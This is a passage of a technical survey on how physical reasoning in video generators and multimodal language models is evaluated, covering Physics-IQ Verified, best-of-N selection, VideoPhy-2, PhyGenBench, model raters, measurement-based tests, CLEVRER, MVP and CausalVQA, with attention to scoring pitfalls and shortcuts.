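Cleaning the film lowered every score. Wan 2.2 lost the most, 4.3 points, which suggests that some of its lead came from reproducing motion unrelated to the experiment. The new scores are a little too low for all the generators, though, because the old prompts describe turntables that keep turning, while the cleaned film shows them standing still. The cleaning also raised the ceiling for spatiotemporal IoU by about 17%, which lowers scores regardless of what the generator produces.

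The new averaging raised every score by 2 to 4 points and left the ranking alone.

Four of the 15 pairs of generators swapped places between the original benchmark and the corrected one, giving a Kendall's τ of 0.46 between the two rankings. The new prompts alone caused three of the swaps, in which Grok passed Wan and both Cosmos and Sora passed P-Video. The fourth, HunyuanVideo passing Wan, appears only when the tester also cleans the filmed footage.

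Some of these swaps are between models with nearly equal scores. Sora 2, for example, finished 1.2 points ahead of P-Video, whose score varied by about 1.8 points from run to run. Still, the ranking as a whole changed more than chance would explain. When the team repeatedly drew new sets of videos from the four runs, rankings agreed almost perfectly within the same version of the benchmark but only moderately between versions. The best-supported change is that Wan 2.2, which led the original ranking by 2.5 points, finished 2.6 points behind Grok.

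### Where scores stand now

Scores have risen quickly since the audit. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with the Physics-IQ Verified leaderboard as of 8 October 2026. The table shows the scores of systems that start from an image and make one video per scene, leaving out several lower entries.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| K2V with Wan2.2-14B | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 large | 51.1 |
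| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| K2V with Wan2.2-5B | 50.0 |
| Cosmos3-Super with Physis-Lang | 48.2 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| Wan2.2-14B | 32.2 |

K2V uses an existing video generator without extra training. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, predicts how the scene will develop over the next five seconds, has an image editor draw a few key moments, and checks the drawings. Wan2.2 then fills in the motion between them. K2V raised the score of the small version of Wan2.2 (5 billion parameters) from 27.7 to 50.0, far above the large version's score without K2V.

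The result is better evidence about the physical reasoning of language models than about video generators. The full method scored 56.0 on the centre camera, and it still scored 48.6 when the planner supplied only the first and last frames, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing how the scene ends. Replacing both the planner and the editor with open models cut the score to 40.2, so their quality matters too.

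Part of the gain has little to do with predicting events. Matching the colours of the generated frames to the opening image added 3.3 points on the centre camera. Another 4.1 points came from extra steps that hold the picture still when nothing should be moving. Both changes make the video more physically accurate, but a developer could make them without improving the system's ability to predict whether the dominoes reach the end of the row.

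### Starting from an image or a clip

A rolling ball's speed can be estimated from a clip, but from the switch frame alone it has to be inferred from the prompt or from what usually happens. Motamed and colleagues tested two generators both ways, and both did better from a clip. VideoPoet scored 29.5 from a clip and 20.3 from the switch frame, and Lumiere scored 23.0 and 19.0.

Starting a generator from a video clip is a better test of whether it can continue motion correctly. Starting from a single image works with more generators, but the score depends more on the prompt. The two kinds of score don't belong in the same ranking, and the leaderboard figures above cover only videos generated from images.

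### Picking the best of several generations

A generator makes a different video each time it runs. A tester can therefore make several videos of each scene and submit only the one that a separate model, the *selector*, rates as most plausible. The selector has no access to the real ending.

Internò and colleagues tested ways of choosing among several generated videos of the same scene. They used MAGI-1, a generator with 24 billion parameters, to make 16 videos from clips of each of the 198 scenes, and measured the results with the original Physics-IQ score. A single video per scene scored 50.0. Selecting with GEOPHYS, which favours videos whose image features change smoothly over time, raised the score to 64.5. Selecting by V-JEPA 2's prediction error gave 62.3, and asking the language model Qwen3-VL whether each video was plausible gave about 55. Picking the video with the highest actual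 score gave 72.9, which is the most any selector could achieve with these videos, though no real system could select this way.

The way GEOPHYS combines its four encoders may have inflated its results on impossible events. The same mistake couldn't directly raise the score here, which comes from comparing the chosen video with the film. Selection with V-JEPA 2 also reached this level, scoring 62.6, the highest published score that Rädsch and colleagues found on the original benchmark.

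The results for generators that start from an image are less reliable. One table gives three generators identical IoU values to three decimal places, both without selection and with four of the selectors, which is almost certainly an error. The Physics-IQ Verified leaderboard is a better guide. Starting from an image, MAGI-1 scored 30.2 alone and 33.7 with GEOPHYS as its selector. Two stronger systems also gained modestly from picking the best of eight: FLUX 3 large rose from 51.1 to 54.7 and Odyssey 3 Pro from 50.0 to 54.7.

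Selection probably helps partly by avoiding unwanted motion. In the MAGI-1 experiment, the selectors with higher Physics-IQ scores also chose videos with less movement. A video with a drifting camera or a hand that shouldn't be there has a much lower IoU, so rejecting such videos raises the score even if the selector can't judge whether dominoes fall realistically.

The same experiment partly weakens the case against picture-quality measures. When only the selector changed and the generator stayed the same, FVD closely followed the Physics-IQ score (a rank correlation of −0.96, where lower FVD is better). So did LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two frames look (−0.89). Both compare the chosen videos with the real endings. A general quality score that doesn't use the real endings hardly changed. FVD may therefore be a reasonable substitute for the Physics-IQ score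 when comparing versions of one generator, though the evidence comes from a handful of selectors. The result doesn't necessarily extend to comparisons between different generators, because they also differ in colour, sharpness and style.

Making 16 videos of a scene and selecting one takes about 16 times as much computing as making a single video. Papers should report the number of videos per scene with every score, and for a fair comparison, every system should make the same number.

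### When a different ending is also right

Physics-IQ compares each generated video with one real recording. If a tower of blocks could fall left or right, and the film shows it falling left, a physically plausible video of it falling right gets a low score. Rädsch and colleagues accept that this can happen, and the corrected benchmark doesn't remove the problem.

The benchmark's design limits the range of possible endings. The switch frame usually comes after the event has begun, which already rules out many endings, and clearer prompts rule out more. The second take shows how much the result varies when people repeat the experiment. If two real runs barely overlap, the ceiling is low, so a generator needs less overlap to score well.

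The ceiling is a rough correction, though, because it rests on a single repeat. The new averaging also slightly lowers a perfect system's score. Suppose two experiments both have a ceiling of 0.5, and a third real take scores 0.4 on one and 0.6 on the other. The original method would give it (0.4 + 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5), which is 1. The new one gives 0.8 for the first and caps the second at 1, for an average of 0.9. Real footage would therefore usually score somewhat below 100 on Physics-IQ Verified.

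Chance seems to account for a good deal of the gap, because a generated video can end in a valid way that differs from the film. A generator that makes many videos of each scene should sometimes match the filmed ending. When MAGI-1 made 16 videos per scene, the closest ones scored 72.9 on the original benchmark, up from 50.0 with one video per scene. The other 27 points remain unexplained, though some may reflect limits on how precisely a generator can draw a scene.

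O'Mahony and colleagues gave the small Wan2.2 up to six evenly spaced frames from the real ending, using the centre camera only. The score rose to 67.4 and levelled off, so the model still lost about a third of the points even with six correct frames. Some of that loss comes from bad physics, since Wan2.2 sometimes makes a ball curve between two correct positions. Some probably comes from differences in colour, texture and exact timing. They also judge that their full method fixes almost all the implausible motion in their test scenes, yet it scores 55.

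Physics-IQ Verified is better at ranking systems that ran under the same conditions than at measuring how far any of them is from understanding physics, so a score of 55 doesn't mean that 45% of the physics is wrong. To see whether a low score reflects a real mistake, testers can now compare each video's score with its ceiling. Failures on experiments that repeat almost exactly, such as a row of dominoes, are much stronger evidence of bad physics than failures on splashes. For experiments that vary a lot, it would be fairer to film five or ten takes and score each generated video against the closest one, as long as the ceiling came from real takes scored in the same way.

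## Judging generated video without reference footage

Physics-IQ can compare a generated video with footage of the real event, but a video generated from a text prompt alone has no such footage. The prompt "a stone drops into a pond" doesn't specify the stone, the height or the camera angle, so many different videos would be correct.

There are two ways to judge a generated clip without reference footage. People or multimodal language models can rate how plausible it looks, or software can track the objects and check their motion against a physical law. Raters can handle almost any clip but often disagree, while measurement needs a scene designed for it.

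### VideoPhy-2: two ratings and a joint score

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) draws on 197 actions from existing video datasets. Sports and other physical activities make up 143 of them, and the other 54 are interactions with objects, such as bending something until it breaks. A language model wrote 20 prompts for each action, describing only events that a camera could show. The standard test uses three prompts per action, or 590 in total, and one video per prompt.

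Three people rate each video from 1 to 5 for *semantic adherence* (whether it shows what the prompt describes) and for *physical commonsense* (whether it obeys everyday physics). People who rate the physics don't see the prompt, so a video that ignores its prompt can still get full marks for physics. The tester averages and rounds the three ratings. The main score, *joint performance*, is the share of videos rated at least 4 on both scales.

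The joint score is needed because the ratings for following the prompt and for getting the physics right are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14. Bansal and colleagues rejected scoring physics only on the videos that follow their prompts, because a generator that followed one prompt in a thousand, and got the physics right in that one video, would score 100%.

Raters also check specific rules, such as that a tennis ball should follow a curved path under gravity. The rules are based on the video rather than the prompt, because generators often depart from their prompts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash describes the video, then proposes three rules from that description. Raters mark each rule as followed, broken or impossible to judge, and can add other violations.

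The best of seven generators, Wan2.1, had a joint score of 32.6%. OpenAI's Sora scored 23.3%, but on only 60 videos, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way. Generators broke about 40% of the rules on conservation of mass and momentum, but fewer than 20% of those on reflection and buoyancy. The benchmark also has a hard subset of 60 actions, on which Wan2.1 scored 21.9%. These actions were chosen because CogVideoX-5B failed on them every time, so a ranking on that subset should leave CogVideoX-5B out.

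### PhyGenBench: one law per prompt

*Towards World Simulator* (Meng, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced PhyGenBench, which has 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws in mechanics, optics, heat and material properties. Each prompt tests one law and leaves out the result. For example, one prompt places a piece of iron on the surface of a tank of water, and the video should show it sinking.

PhyGenEval uses several models to score each video. GPT-4o first turns the prompt and its physical law into questions for that video. The scoring then has three stages, shown here for an egg thrown at a rock.

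1. *Key event.* Software finds the frame that best matches the expected event, and a model checks that frame and its neighbours for a broken egg.
2. *Order.* A model compares the first frame, the key frame and the last frame to check that the egg touched the rock before it cracked.
3. *Naturalness.* A model rates the whole video against a standard written for that prompt.

Each stage gives 0 to 3 points, and the final score is the average rounded down, so stage scores of 3, 3 and 2 give a 2. Meng and colleagues report results on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the best generator in 2024, Runway's Gen-3, scored 0.51. O'Mahony and colleagues later raised the best published score from 0.56 to 0.63 with K2V. They note that PhyGenBench mostly tests whether individual frames look right, such as the colour of a burning metal's flame, whereas Physics-IQ mostly tests motion.

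Tying each prompt to one law makes scoring simple, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the generated video may mainly involve a different law. If the prompt has a stone resting on the water and the generator shows it falling from a height, the video is mainly about gravity, and the questions about buoyancy no longer fit it well.

### How far to trust a model rater

Human ratings are the usual standard for model raters, though people don't fully agree either. Agreement between VideoPhy-2's raters was between 75% and 80%.

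The table shows how closely several model raters matched human ratings of physics.

| Rater | What it rated | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | VideoPhy-2 videos, 1 to 5 | 0.11 |
| VideoPhy-2's own trained rater | VideoPhy-2 videos, 1 to 5 | 0.37 |
| PhyGenEval | One expected event per video, 0 to 3 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | PhysVista videos, 1 to 5 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | PhysVista videos, 1 to 5 | 0.56 |
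| Claude Opus 5.5 | PhysVista videos, 1 to 5 | 0.59 |

The PhyGenEval figure is a rank correlation and the others are ordinary correlations, so small differences between them mean little.

VideoPhy-2's rater is a 7-billion-parameter model that Bansal and colleagues trained on about 50,000 human judgements. It matched human ratings better than Gemini 2.0 Flash did, but its correlation with them was 0.37, which accounts for only about 14% of their variation. It was 79.1% accurate at deciding whether a video passes the joint score. But most videos fail, so a rater that nearly always answers "fail" will usually be right. An older rater reached 75.6% accuracy while finding almost none of the videos that passed.

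PhyGenEval did much better than general-purpose raters, probably because it is given the relevant physical law and checks for a particular result. On the same videos, the general-purpose raters' scores had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.19 or less. Some passed an egg that bounced off a rock like rubber, apparently because the motion was smooth and consistent. PhyGenEval gave every generator a higher average than people did, by 0.03 to 0.09, but ranked the eight generators in nearly the same order. Meng and colleagues tested it only on PhyGenBench, so its accuracy may not carry over to prompts without one clear expected result.

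*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 language models 200 videos to score from 1 to 5 and 100 pairs to compare. The generated videos and their human ratings come from VideoPhy-2, with equal numbers at each rating. Real videos automatically count as 5.

Many models used only a small part of the scale. Kimi K2.5 and the small Qwen3-VL-8B gave most videos the top score of 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended towards the lowest score. A model that always answers 5 will be right about every real video without judging any of them.

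The best correlations in PhysVista are much higher than VideoPhy-2's 0.37, partly because of the benchmark's design. PhysVista has equal numbers of videos at each rating, so its ratings are more spread out than those of a typical batch of generated videos, and a wider spread usually raises a correlation. It also includes real videos, so a model can raise its correlation by recognising AI-made footage instead of judging physics.

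In the comparison task, the models had to choose the more plausible video in each pair. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest, choosing correctly 59% of the time, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 57% and GPT-6 Sol at 54%. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the three are effectively tied. The models did best when one video was real and the other generated, and much worse when both were generated. When both videos were real, and so equally plausible, the models still tended to choose one.

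Model raters do much better on narrow questions. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on conditions such as whether a red ball speeds up as it falls, using videos with existing human annotations or known simulator states. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched the reference score exactly on 95.3% of the videos. A tester who needs a model rater should therefore break "is this plausible?" into questions about specific events, as PhyGenEval does.

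Even narrow questions can fail if the rater gets too few frames. Cui and colleagues' rater for basic events receives four frames per second. A ball dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, so at most two frames would show the fall.

### Checking motion against a law

A pendulum shows how measurement works without a reference film. For small swings, the time $T$ that a pendulum of length $L$ takes to swing out and back is

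$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The period grows with the square root of the length, so quadrupling the length doubles the period.

Suppose a generated clip shows two pendulums side by side, with strings 50 and 200 pixels long. Software tracks each weight and counts the frames from one leftmost point to the next. If the short pendulum takes 20 frames per full swing, the long one should take 40. The unknown scale and frame rate cancel in the ratio, as they do for two balls falling in the same clip, so slow motion doesn't affect the result.

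Comparing two pendulums in the same clip cancels out the unknown scale and playback speed only if both hang at the same distance from the camera and the clip keeps a steady pace. The size of the swing also matters slightly, since a pendulum released at 30° takes about 1.3% longer per swing than the same pendulum released at 15°.

Other laws give similar tests. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* checks whether a ball thrown at 45° rises to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before returning to its launch height. A wheel that rolls without slipping should move at a speed equal to its rate of turning multiplied by its radius.

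According to Cui and colleagues, *Morpheus* (2025) applies this approach to conservation laws, starting the generators from filmed scenes but checking their videos against the law. A pendulum can be used to test conservation of energy. As the weight falls, it should gain as much kinetic energy as it loses in potential energy, so a graph of its squared speed against its height should be a straight line. The tester can check this without knowing the scale, but would need the scale to tell whether gravity has the right strength.

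### World Models' Last Exam in Physics

This October 2026 benchmark has 40 tasks in nine groups, ranging from collisions and pendulums to melting ice, magnets and soap bubbles. Each task supplies an opening image and a prompt, which the designers revised until the quantities to measure were visible. Eight generators each made four videos per task, 1,280 in all.

Before a measurement can count, the video has to pass a screen. The language model Qwen3.6-27B gives it a consistency score $C$ from 0 to 100, based on whether the objects persist and the event is visible. Tracking software measures the motion and produces a physics score $P$, also from 0 to 100. The final score is

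$$S = 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P$$

but $P$ counts as zero if $C$ is below 80. A video with perfect measured physics therefore scores 97 if the rater gives it a consistency of 80, and about 12 if the rater gives it 79. On the light-reflection task, MiniMax-H3 averaged 70.1 for physics but only 49.8 overall, because the screen rejected some of its videos. So the benchmark doesn't entirely avoid the weaknesses of model raters.

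ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored highest, with 57.8, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9 and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super with 42.5. CogVideoX1.5 scored lowest, with 18.8. Every free-fall video passed the screen, but the average physics score on that task was about 14, so the falls looked coherent but their acceleration was wrong.

The designers tested the measuring software on 480 simple animations that obeyed the laws exactly, and these scored 97.5 for physics on average. This shows that the formulas work on clean pictures, but not that the software can follow a blurred ball in a cluttered generated scene.

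The scores also depend on how each task turns an error into points. Most tasks use $1/(1 + |e|/a)$, where $e$ is the error and $a$ is a tolerance the designers chose for that task. An error equal to the tolerance scores 0.5.

In the task on pendulum length, one string is twice as long as the other. Suppose a generated video shows both pendulums swinging with the same perfectly regular period. The main measure compares the squared ratio of the periods with the ratio of the lengths. Its error is 1 and its tolerance is 0.20, so it gives 0.17. But the physics score averages this with a measure of how regular the swings are, which gives 1, so the physics score is 58. The final score is about 65 if the video passes the screen with full marks.

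No generator did much better than that. The highest score on the task was 67.1, and the next three were between 61.9 and 66.2. These scores are no evidence that the generators took the length of the string into account, though they don't prove that the generators ignored it, since each is an average over four videos.

Tolerances also make some tasks look easier than others. All eight generators scored above 93 on connected vessels, where liquid should settle at the same level in both arms of a tube. The error is the difference in level divided by at least the height of the frame, and the tolerance is 1. A video in which the levels differed by a tenth of the frame's height would be obviously wrong but could still score about 96. The free-fall task has a tolerance of 0.10, so its much lower scores partly reflect stricter marking.

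### PhysQ2QBench: from "does it fall?" to "how fast?"

A low score on a measured test could mean that the event never happened in the video or that it happened at the wrong rate. PhysQ2QBench, from November 2026, distinguishes these cases by testing related scenes at five levels. The table shows the levels for falling balls.

| Level | Question | How the tester answers it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does a released ball fall? | Model rater, 1 to 5 |
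| L1 | In a second clip with a higher release, does the ball land later? | Model rater, yes or no |
| L2 | Of two balls released together, does the lower one land first? | Model rater, yes or no |
| L3 | Does one ball's distance fallen grow with the square of the time? | Measurement |
| L4 | Does the ratio of two balls' fall times match the square root of the ratio of the distances? | Measurement |

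The benchmark has 594 inputs and 23 tasks, including fluids, optics, electromagnetism and heat. Not every scene supports every level. A clip of one pendulum can show whether its period stays constant (L3), but testing the effect of length in one clip (L4) requires two pendulums.

Cui and colleagues tested eight generators. The two proprietary models, MiniMax-H3 and Seedance 2.5, averaged 3.41 out of 5 at L0, while the six open models averaged 2.53. The gap was proportionally wider at L1 (0.69 against 0.31, out of 1) and L2 (0.67 against 0.33). The proprietary models averaged 0.76 at L3 and 0.67 at L4. Across all eight generators and six areas of physics, L4 scores were lower than L3 scores in 42 of 48 cases, which suggests that generators are better at keeping one object's motion regular than at giving two objects the right relation.

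More direct evidence comes from how much two objects in a scene differ. Cui and colleagues divided the logarithm of the measured ratio between the objects by the logarithm of the ratio the law predicts. A result of 1 means the full difference is present, and 0 means the objects behave identically. The median was 0.168 for MiniMax-H3 and 0.330 for Seedance 2.5. At those values, a pendulum four times as long as its neighbour would take only 1.12 or 1.26 times as long to swing, instead of twice as long. This fits the suspiciously uniform scores on the pendulum task in the other benchmark.

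The L3 and L4 scores need careful reading for the same reason. The score for a positive ratio is the smaller of the measured and predicted values divided by the larger. Two pendulums with the same period would score 0.71 if their periods should differ by a factor of 1.41, and 0.5 if they should differ by a factor of 2. A score of 0.67 at L4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a generator that treats all objects alike would score.

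PhysQ2QBench also corrects for movement towards or away from the camera, which doesn't cancel out of the ratio between two measurements. Suppose a ball falls four times as far in the second measurement as in the first, but drifts from 1.10 to 1.20 metres from the camera. It looks smaller and seems to move less, so the measured ratio is 4 × 1.10/1.20, or 3.67. On motion-capture recordings of real balls, the correction cut the average error in relative depth from 12.5% to 4.6%. The correction works only for balls on straight paths in front of a fixed camera.

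### Lost objects and still clips

Tracking fails when the object disappears, splits or changes shape, as often happens in generated video. The tester then has to decide how to score the missing measurement. World Models' Last Exam usually gives it zero, the same score as a measured violation. All eight generators scored zero for physics on melting ice with a stone inside, where the water level should drop slightly once the stone sinks. Since a change too small to measure also scores zero on this task, those results may partly reflect the limits of the measurement.

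Cui and colleagues instead propose reporting a combined score as a range. If six of ten comparisons average 0.8 and the other four can't be measured, the overall score lies between 0.48 and 0.88. A wide range means the score depends heavily on the missing cases.

A clip in which nothing moves can score too well, because a still picture breaks few physical laws. In VideoPhy-2 it could earn a high physics rating, and would fail only because it doesn't follow the prompt. One task in World Models' Last Exam shows two blocks on a board that tilts until they slide. If both blocks stay put, each measure gives 0.7, so the video could score 74.5 if it passes the screening. Six of the eight generators averaged less than that on the task.

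### Choosing between raters and measurement

| | People | Model raters | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 76 cents per video in VideoPhy-2 | Little per video, but training a rater costs more | Little per video, but each new kind of scene needs its own method |
| Coverage | Almost any clip | Almost any clip | Scenes with a visible, measurable relation |
| Typical errors | Disagreement, missing small errors in speed or size | Favouring smooth motion, giving most clips the same score | Losing the object, perspective, crediting still clips |

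Having three people give both ratings and check the rules costs 76 cents per video, so testing one generator on all 590 VideoPhy-2 prompts costs about $450. The human ratings used to train VideoPhy-2's model rater cost another $3,515.

World Models' Last Exam compared its measurements with direct ratings by Qwen3.6-27B. Over 917 pairs of videos from the same task, the measurements put the videos in the same order as a human rater 51.6% of the time, and the direct ratings did so 43.4% of the time. Two human raters agreed with each other on 56.6% of pairs. Qwen3.6-27B is a mid-sized model, so the advantage over stronger model raters may be smaller. Agreement with people is an imperfect test of a measurement, since a fall that is 10% too slow will look fine to most viewers.

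The two methods work best in sequence. A rater can first answer narrow questions about whether the ball fell and stayed the same ball, and software can then measure the fall in the videos that pass. Before trusting the scores, a tester should run the whole procedure on two fake videos of each scene, one that repeats the opening image and one in which both objects move identically. If either scores close to the best generator, the task needs a stricter tolerance or a different measure.

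## Asking about physical events in words

A language model that rates another system's videos is answering questions about them. Testers can also evaluate the language model itself by showing it a video and asking questions with known answers about what happened, why, or what comes next.

Questions became a common format largely because multimodal language models return only text and many companies don't release the internal features that a readout would need. Questions also suit all five tasks. For a ball rolling towards a brick, "Will the ball touch the brick?" is outcome prediction and "Where will the ball be in one second?" is trajectory prediction. "Which is heavier?" is property inference, "Which of these pictures comes next?" is a rough substitute for visual state generation, and "Could this happen?" is VoE detection.

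The wording of a question can give away the answer. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model misjudged the physics, misread the picture or misunderstood the question.

### CLEVRER

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for this kind of test. It has 20,000 simulated five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop, and about 305,000 questions that software generated from the simulator's records. No two objects in a video look alike, so a phrase like "the grey metal cube" always refers to just one. Melnik and colleagues value these clear pictures because testers can study reasoning with little interference from vision errors.

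| Type | Example | Answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | How many metal objects are moving when the video ends? | One word | 219,918 |
| Explanatory | What is responsible for the sphere hitting the cylinder? | All correct options, out of up to four | 33,811 |
| Predictive | Which event will happen next? | All correct options, out of two | 14,298 |
| Counterfactual | Without the grey object, which event will happen? | All correct options, out of up to four | 37,253 |

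CLEVRER's simulator runs for seven seconds but the video shows only the first five, so the answers to the predictive questions come from the last two. Counterfactual questions need a separate run without the object that the question removes. As *PhysMind* (2026) points out, a system can't answer them by deleting one collision from the list of events, because the paths of the remaining objects may change. CoPhy tests a similar ability but requires exact positions, whereas CLEVRER requires only the events.

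The explanatory questions define a cause mechanically. If a sphere hits a cube and then a cylinder, its collision with the cube counts as a cause of its collision with the cylinder, even if the sphere would have hit the cylinder anyway. A system that judges causes by whether the second collision would have happened without the first can therefore lose marks for a sensible answer.

For the three multiple-choice types, Yi and colleagues report two scores. *Per-option accuracy* is the share of options that the system correctly marks as right or wrong. *Per-question accuracy* is the share of questions for which it marks every option correctly. A system that marks three of a question's four options correctly scores 75% per option and 0% per question on that question.

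Guessing at random on each option gives an expected accuracy of 50% per option. A question counts as correct only if every option is judged correctly, so the same guessing gives 25% per question with two options and 6.25% with four. On the predictive questions, giving every option the same answer scored 50.0% per option and 0.0% per question, so each question seems to have one right option and one wrong one. A system that has learned this can pick one of the two at random and score 50% per question, which makes 50% the safer baseline for predictive questions.

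The table gives some of the original results, in per cent. For the multiple-choice types, the per-option score comes first.

| Question type | Random answers | Network given only the text | MAC (V+) | NS-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 29.2 | 34.7 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| Explanatory | 50.1 / 8.1 | 59.7 / 13.6 | 70.5 / 22.3 | 87.6 / 79.6 |
| Predictive | 50.7 / 25.5 | 50.6 / 23.2 | 59.7 / 42.9 | 82.9 / 68.7 |
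| Counterfactual | 50.1 / 10.3 | 53.8 / 3.1 | 63.5 / 25.1 | 74.1 / 42.2 |

MAC (V+), a network adapted from answering questions about still images, could describe the videos but was much worse at explaining or predicting events. NS-DR, the study's own system, did better because it had separate parts for these jobs. It listed the objects in each frame, used a learned simulator to predict their motion, and turned each question into a small program to run on the resulting events. It also had the advantage of training on object outlines and the correct programs for 1,000 questions.

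The text-only network judged almost 60% of the options correctly on the explanatory questions, so the wording contained some clues despite efforts to balance the answers. On the counterfactual questions, it got fewer whole questions right than random answering would, probably because it gave most options in a question the same answer, while nearly every question has both right and wrong options.

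*Think before You Simulate* (2025) has since reported the best results at that time on all four question types. CLEVRER is still in use, and *Asking the World* (2026) takes 1,000 of its videos with 4,280 questions. That is about as many explanatory, predictive and counterfactual questions as 1,000 videos should have, so the descriptive ones seem to be missing. Descriptive questions make up 72% of the original set, so an overall CLEVRER score that includes them mostly measures whether a system can see what happened.

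### Three tests from 2025

Newer benchmarks use more varied material. Chow, Mao and colleagues (2025) built *PhysBench*, a set of 10,002 four-option questions about images and videos that they took from the web and simulators or filmed themselves. The questions cover the properties of objects, their positions and motions relative to one another, the surrounding scene (such as its light or temperature), and events like collisions and flowing liquid. GPT-4o did best of the 75 models, but its scores ranged from 30.2% on scenes, not far above the 25% expected by chance, to 64.8% on relationships between objects. Models that can't take mixed images and video answered a reduced set of questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those of the other models.

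*A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer et al., 2025) presents Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a benchmark of about 55,000 questions. Its videos come from nine sources, including first-person film, robot recordings and older intuitive physics benchmarks. Each question comes with two nearly identical videos that have opposite answers, and a system gets credit only if it answers correctly for both.

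*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses first-person video of activities such as basketball, rock climbing, cooking and bike repair. People wrote the questions, and language models supplied four wrong options for each. Every question has a second version with the wrong options reworded and all five options reshuffled, and a system must get both versions right. Some questions have little to do with physics, such as one about whether there is enough of an ingredient left for another drink.

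| | PhysBench | MVP | CausalVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for | Each question | Both videos of a pair | Both versions of a question |
| Chance level | 25% | 25% | 4% to 20% |
| People | 95.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% |
| Best model at release | GPT-4o, 49.5% | Best open model, 40.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 61.7% |

CausalVQA's chance level is 4% if the system guesses separately on each version of a question, and 20% if it guesses once and chooses the same answer both times.

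These model scores date from 2025, and current models may well do much better. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* accepts new results for MVP and CausalVQA. For MVP, it uses a "mini" set of about 5,000 questions, so reports of MVP scores should name the question set used.

People scored 23 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on CausalVQA, but the two scores were calculated differently. The human score is based on single answers because no person saw both versions of a question. Gemini got 71.6% when scored the same way, which cuts the gap to 13 points. Foss and colleagues also removed the 14% of questions on which people's most common answer differed from the official one, which raises the human score a little.

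The gap varies widely by type of question. The table counts single answers for both.

| Question type | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation (what happens next) | 57.2% | 83.5% |
| Counterfactual (what if something had been different) | 61.8% | 76.6% |
| Hypothetical (what else could happen) | 66.4% | 75.9% |
| Planning (steps towards a goal) | 75.9% | 84.0% |
| Descriptive | 84.2% | 90.6% |

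Of these, anticipation is closest to intuitive physics and has the largest gap, though many of its questions are about what a person will do next.

### Answering without looking

A model can often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, it can say that a glass pushed off a table will break without seeing any video. The simplest check is a *text-only baseline*, which runs the same model on the same questions without the video. On *InfiniteWorld*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept about two-thirds of its score in this test.

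Designers can also use a text-only model to filter the questions. Foss and colleagues removed the roughly 39% of questions for which Llama 3.1 70B got both versions right from the text alone. A different text-only model, Qwen2.5 72B, still scored 25.1% on the final set, six times the lower chance level but only slightly above the higher one. This is weak evidence that many clues remain. Some may remain, because a filter based on one model can miss questions that another model can answer from the text, and people edited the questions after the filtering.

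A *single-frame baseline* tests whether a question can be answered without seeing motion. On CausalVQA, a small Qwen model's score fell from 49.1% to 21.7% when it was given only the last frame. People's scores fell only from 84.8% to 71.8%, so many of the questions can be answered from one picture. Foss and colleagues acknowledge this and think it is hard to avoid in film of everyday activities, where the last frame usually suggests what comes next.

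On PhysBench, three open models did about as well with one frame as with several. Either the questions don't need motion or these models couldn't use it, and a human score on single frames would help show which.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, also recommends shuffling the frames to check whether their order matters. *Video-Index* (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks for such shortcuts, using up to 300 questions from each. Testers who use an older benchmark can follow its example and keep only the questions that need the video.

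Models can also favour an answer because of its position, for example by choosing option A too often. Asking each question again with the options shuffled exposes this. On CausalVQA, Gemini's score fell by 10 points when it had to get both versions right. Some of that fall comes from guessing, since a lucky guess is less likely to succeed twice. A model that knew 56% of the answers and guessed the rest with a 35% success rate would be expected to get the same two scores. That success rate is about what it would get by ruling out two of the five options and guessing among the others.

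The second versions of CausalVQA's questions reword the wrong options but leave the correct one unchanged. Anyone with both versions can therefore find the answer without watching the video, by looking for the option that appears in both. Testers should present the two versions in separate conversations. Unless the released questions differ from this description, keeping the answers private on the leaderboard offers little protection against cheating.

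### Scoring by pair

A text-only baseline shows that a question can be answered without the video, but not whether a model given the video ignored it. Pairs like those in MVP test this better. Suppose the question is "Does the ball hit the brick?" and the answer is yes for one video and no for its near-identical partner. A model that always answers "yes" is right about one video in every pair, so it scores 50% per question and 0% per pair. Tossing a coin for each video also scores 50% per question on average, but 25% per pair.

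| Strategy | Per question | Per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes", or any answer based only on the text | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss for each video | 50% | 25% |
| Sees the difference in 20% of pairs, tosses a coin on the rest | 60% | 40% |
| Sees the difference in 40% of pairs, answers "yes" to the rest | 70% | 40% |

The bottom two rows have the same pair score, although one model distinguishes the two videos twice as often. The 40.2% that the best open model scored on MVP could come from either kind of behaviour, so papers should report per-question accuracy as well as the pair score. If per-question accuracy $q$ is at least 50%, the pair score lies between $2q-1$ and $q$. A pair score near $2q-1$ suggests that the model often gives both videos the same answer.

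The chance level of 25% also holds only if the model sees one video at a time. If a prompt shows both and mentions that the answers differ, guessing scores 50%.

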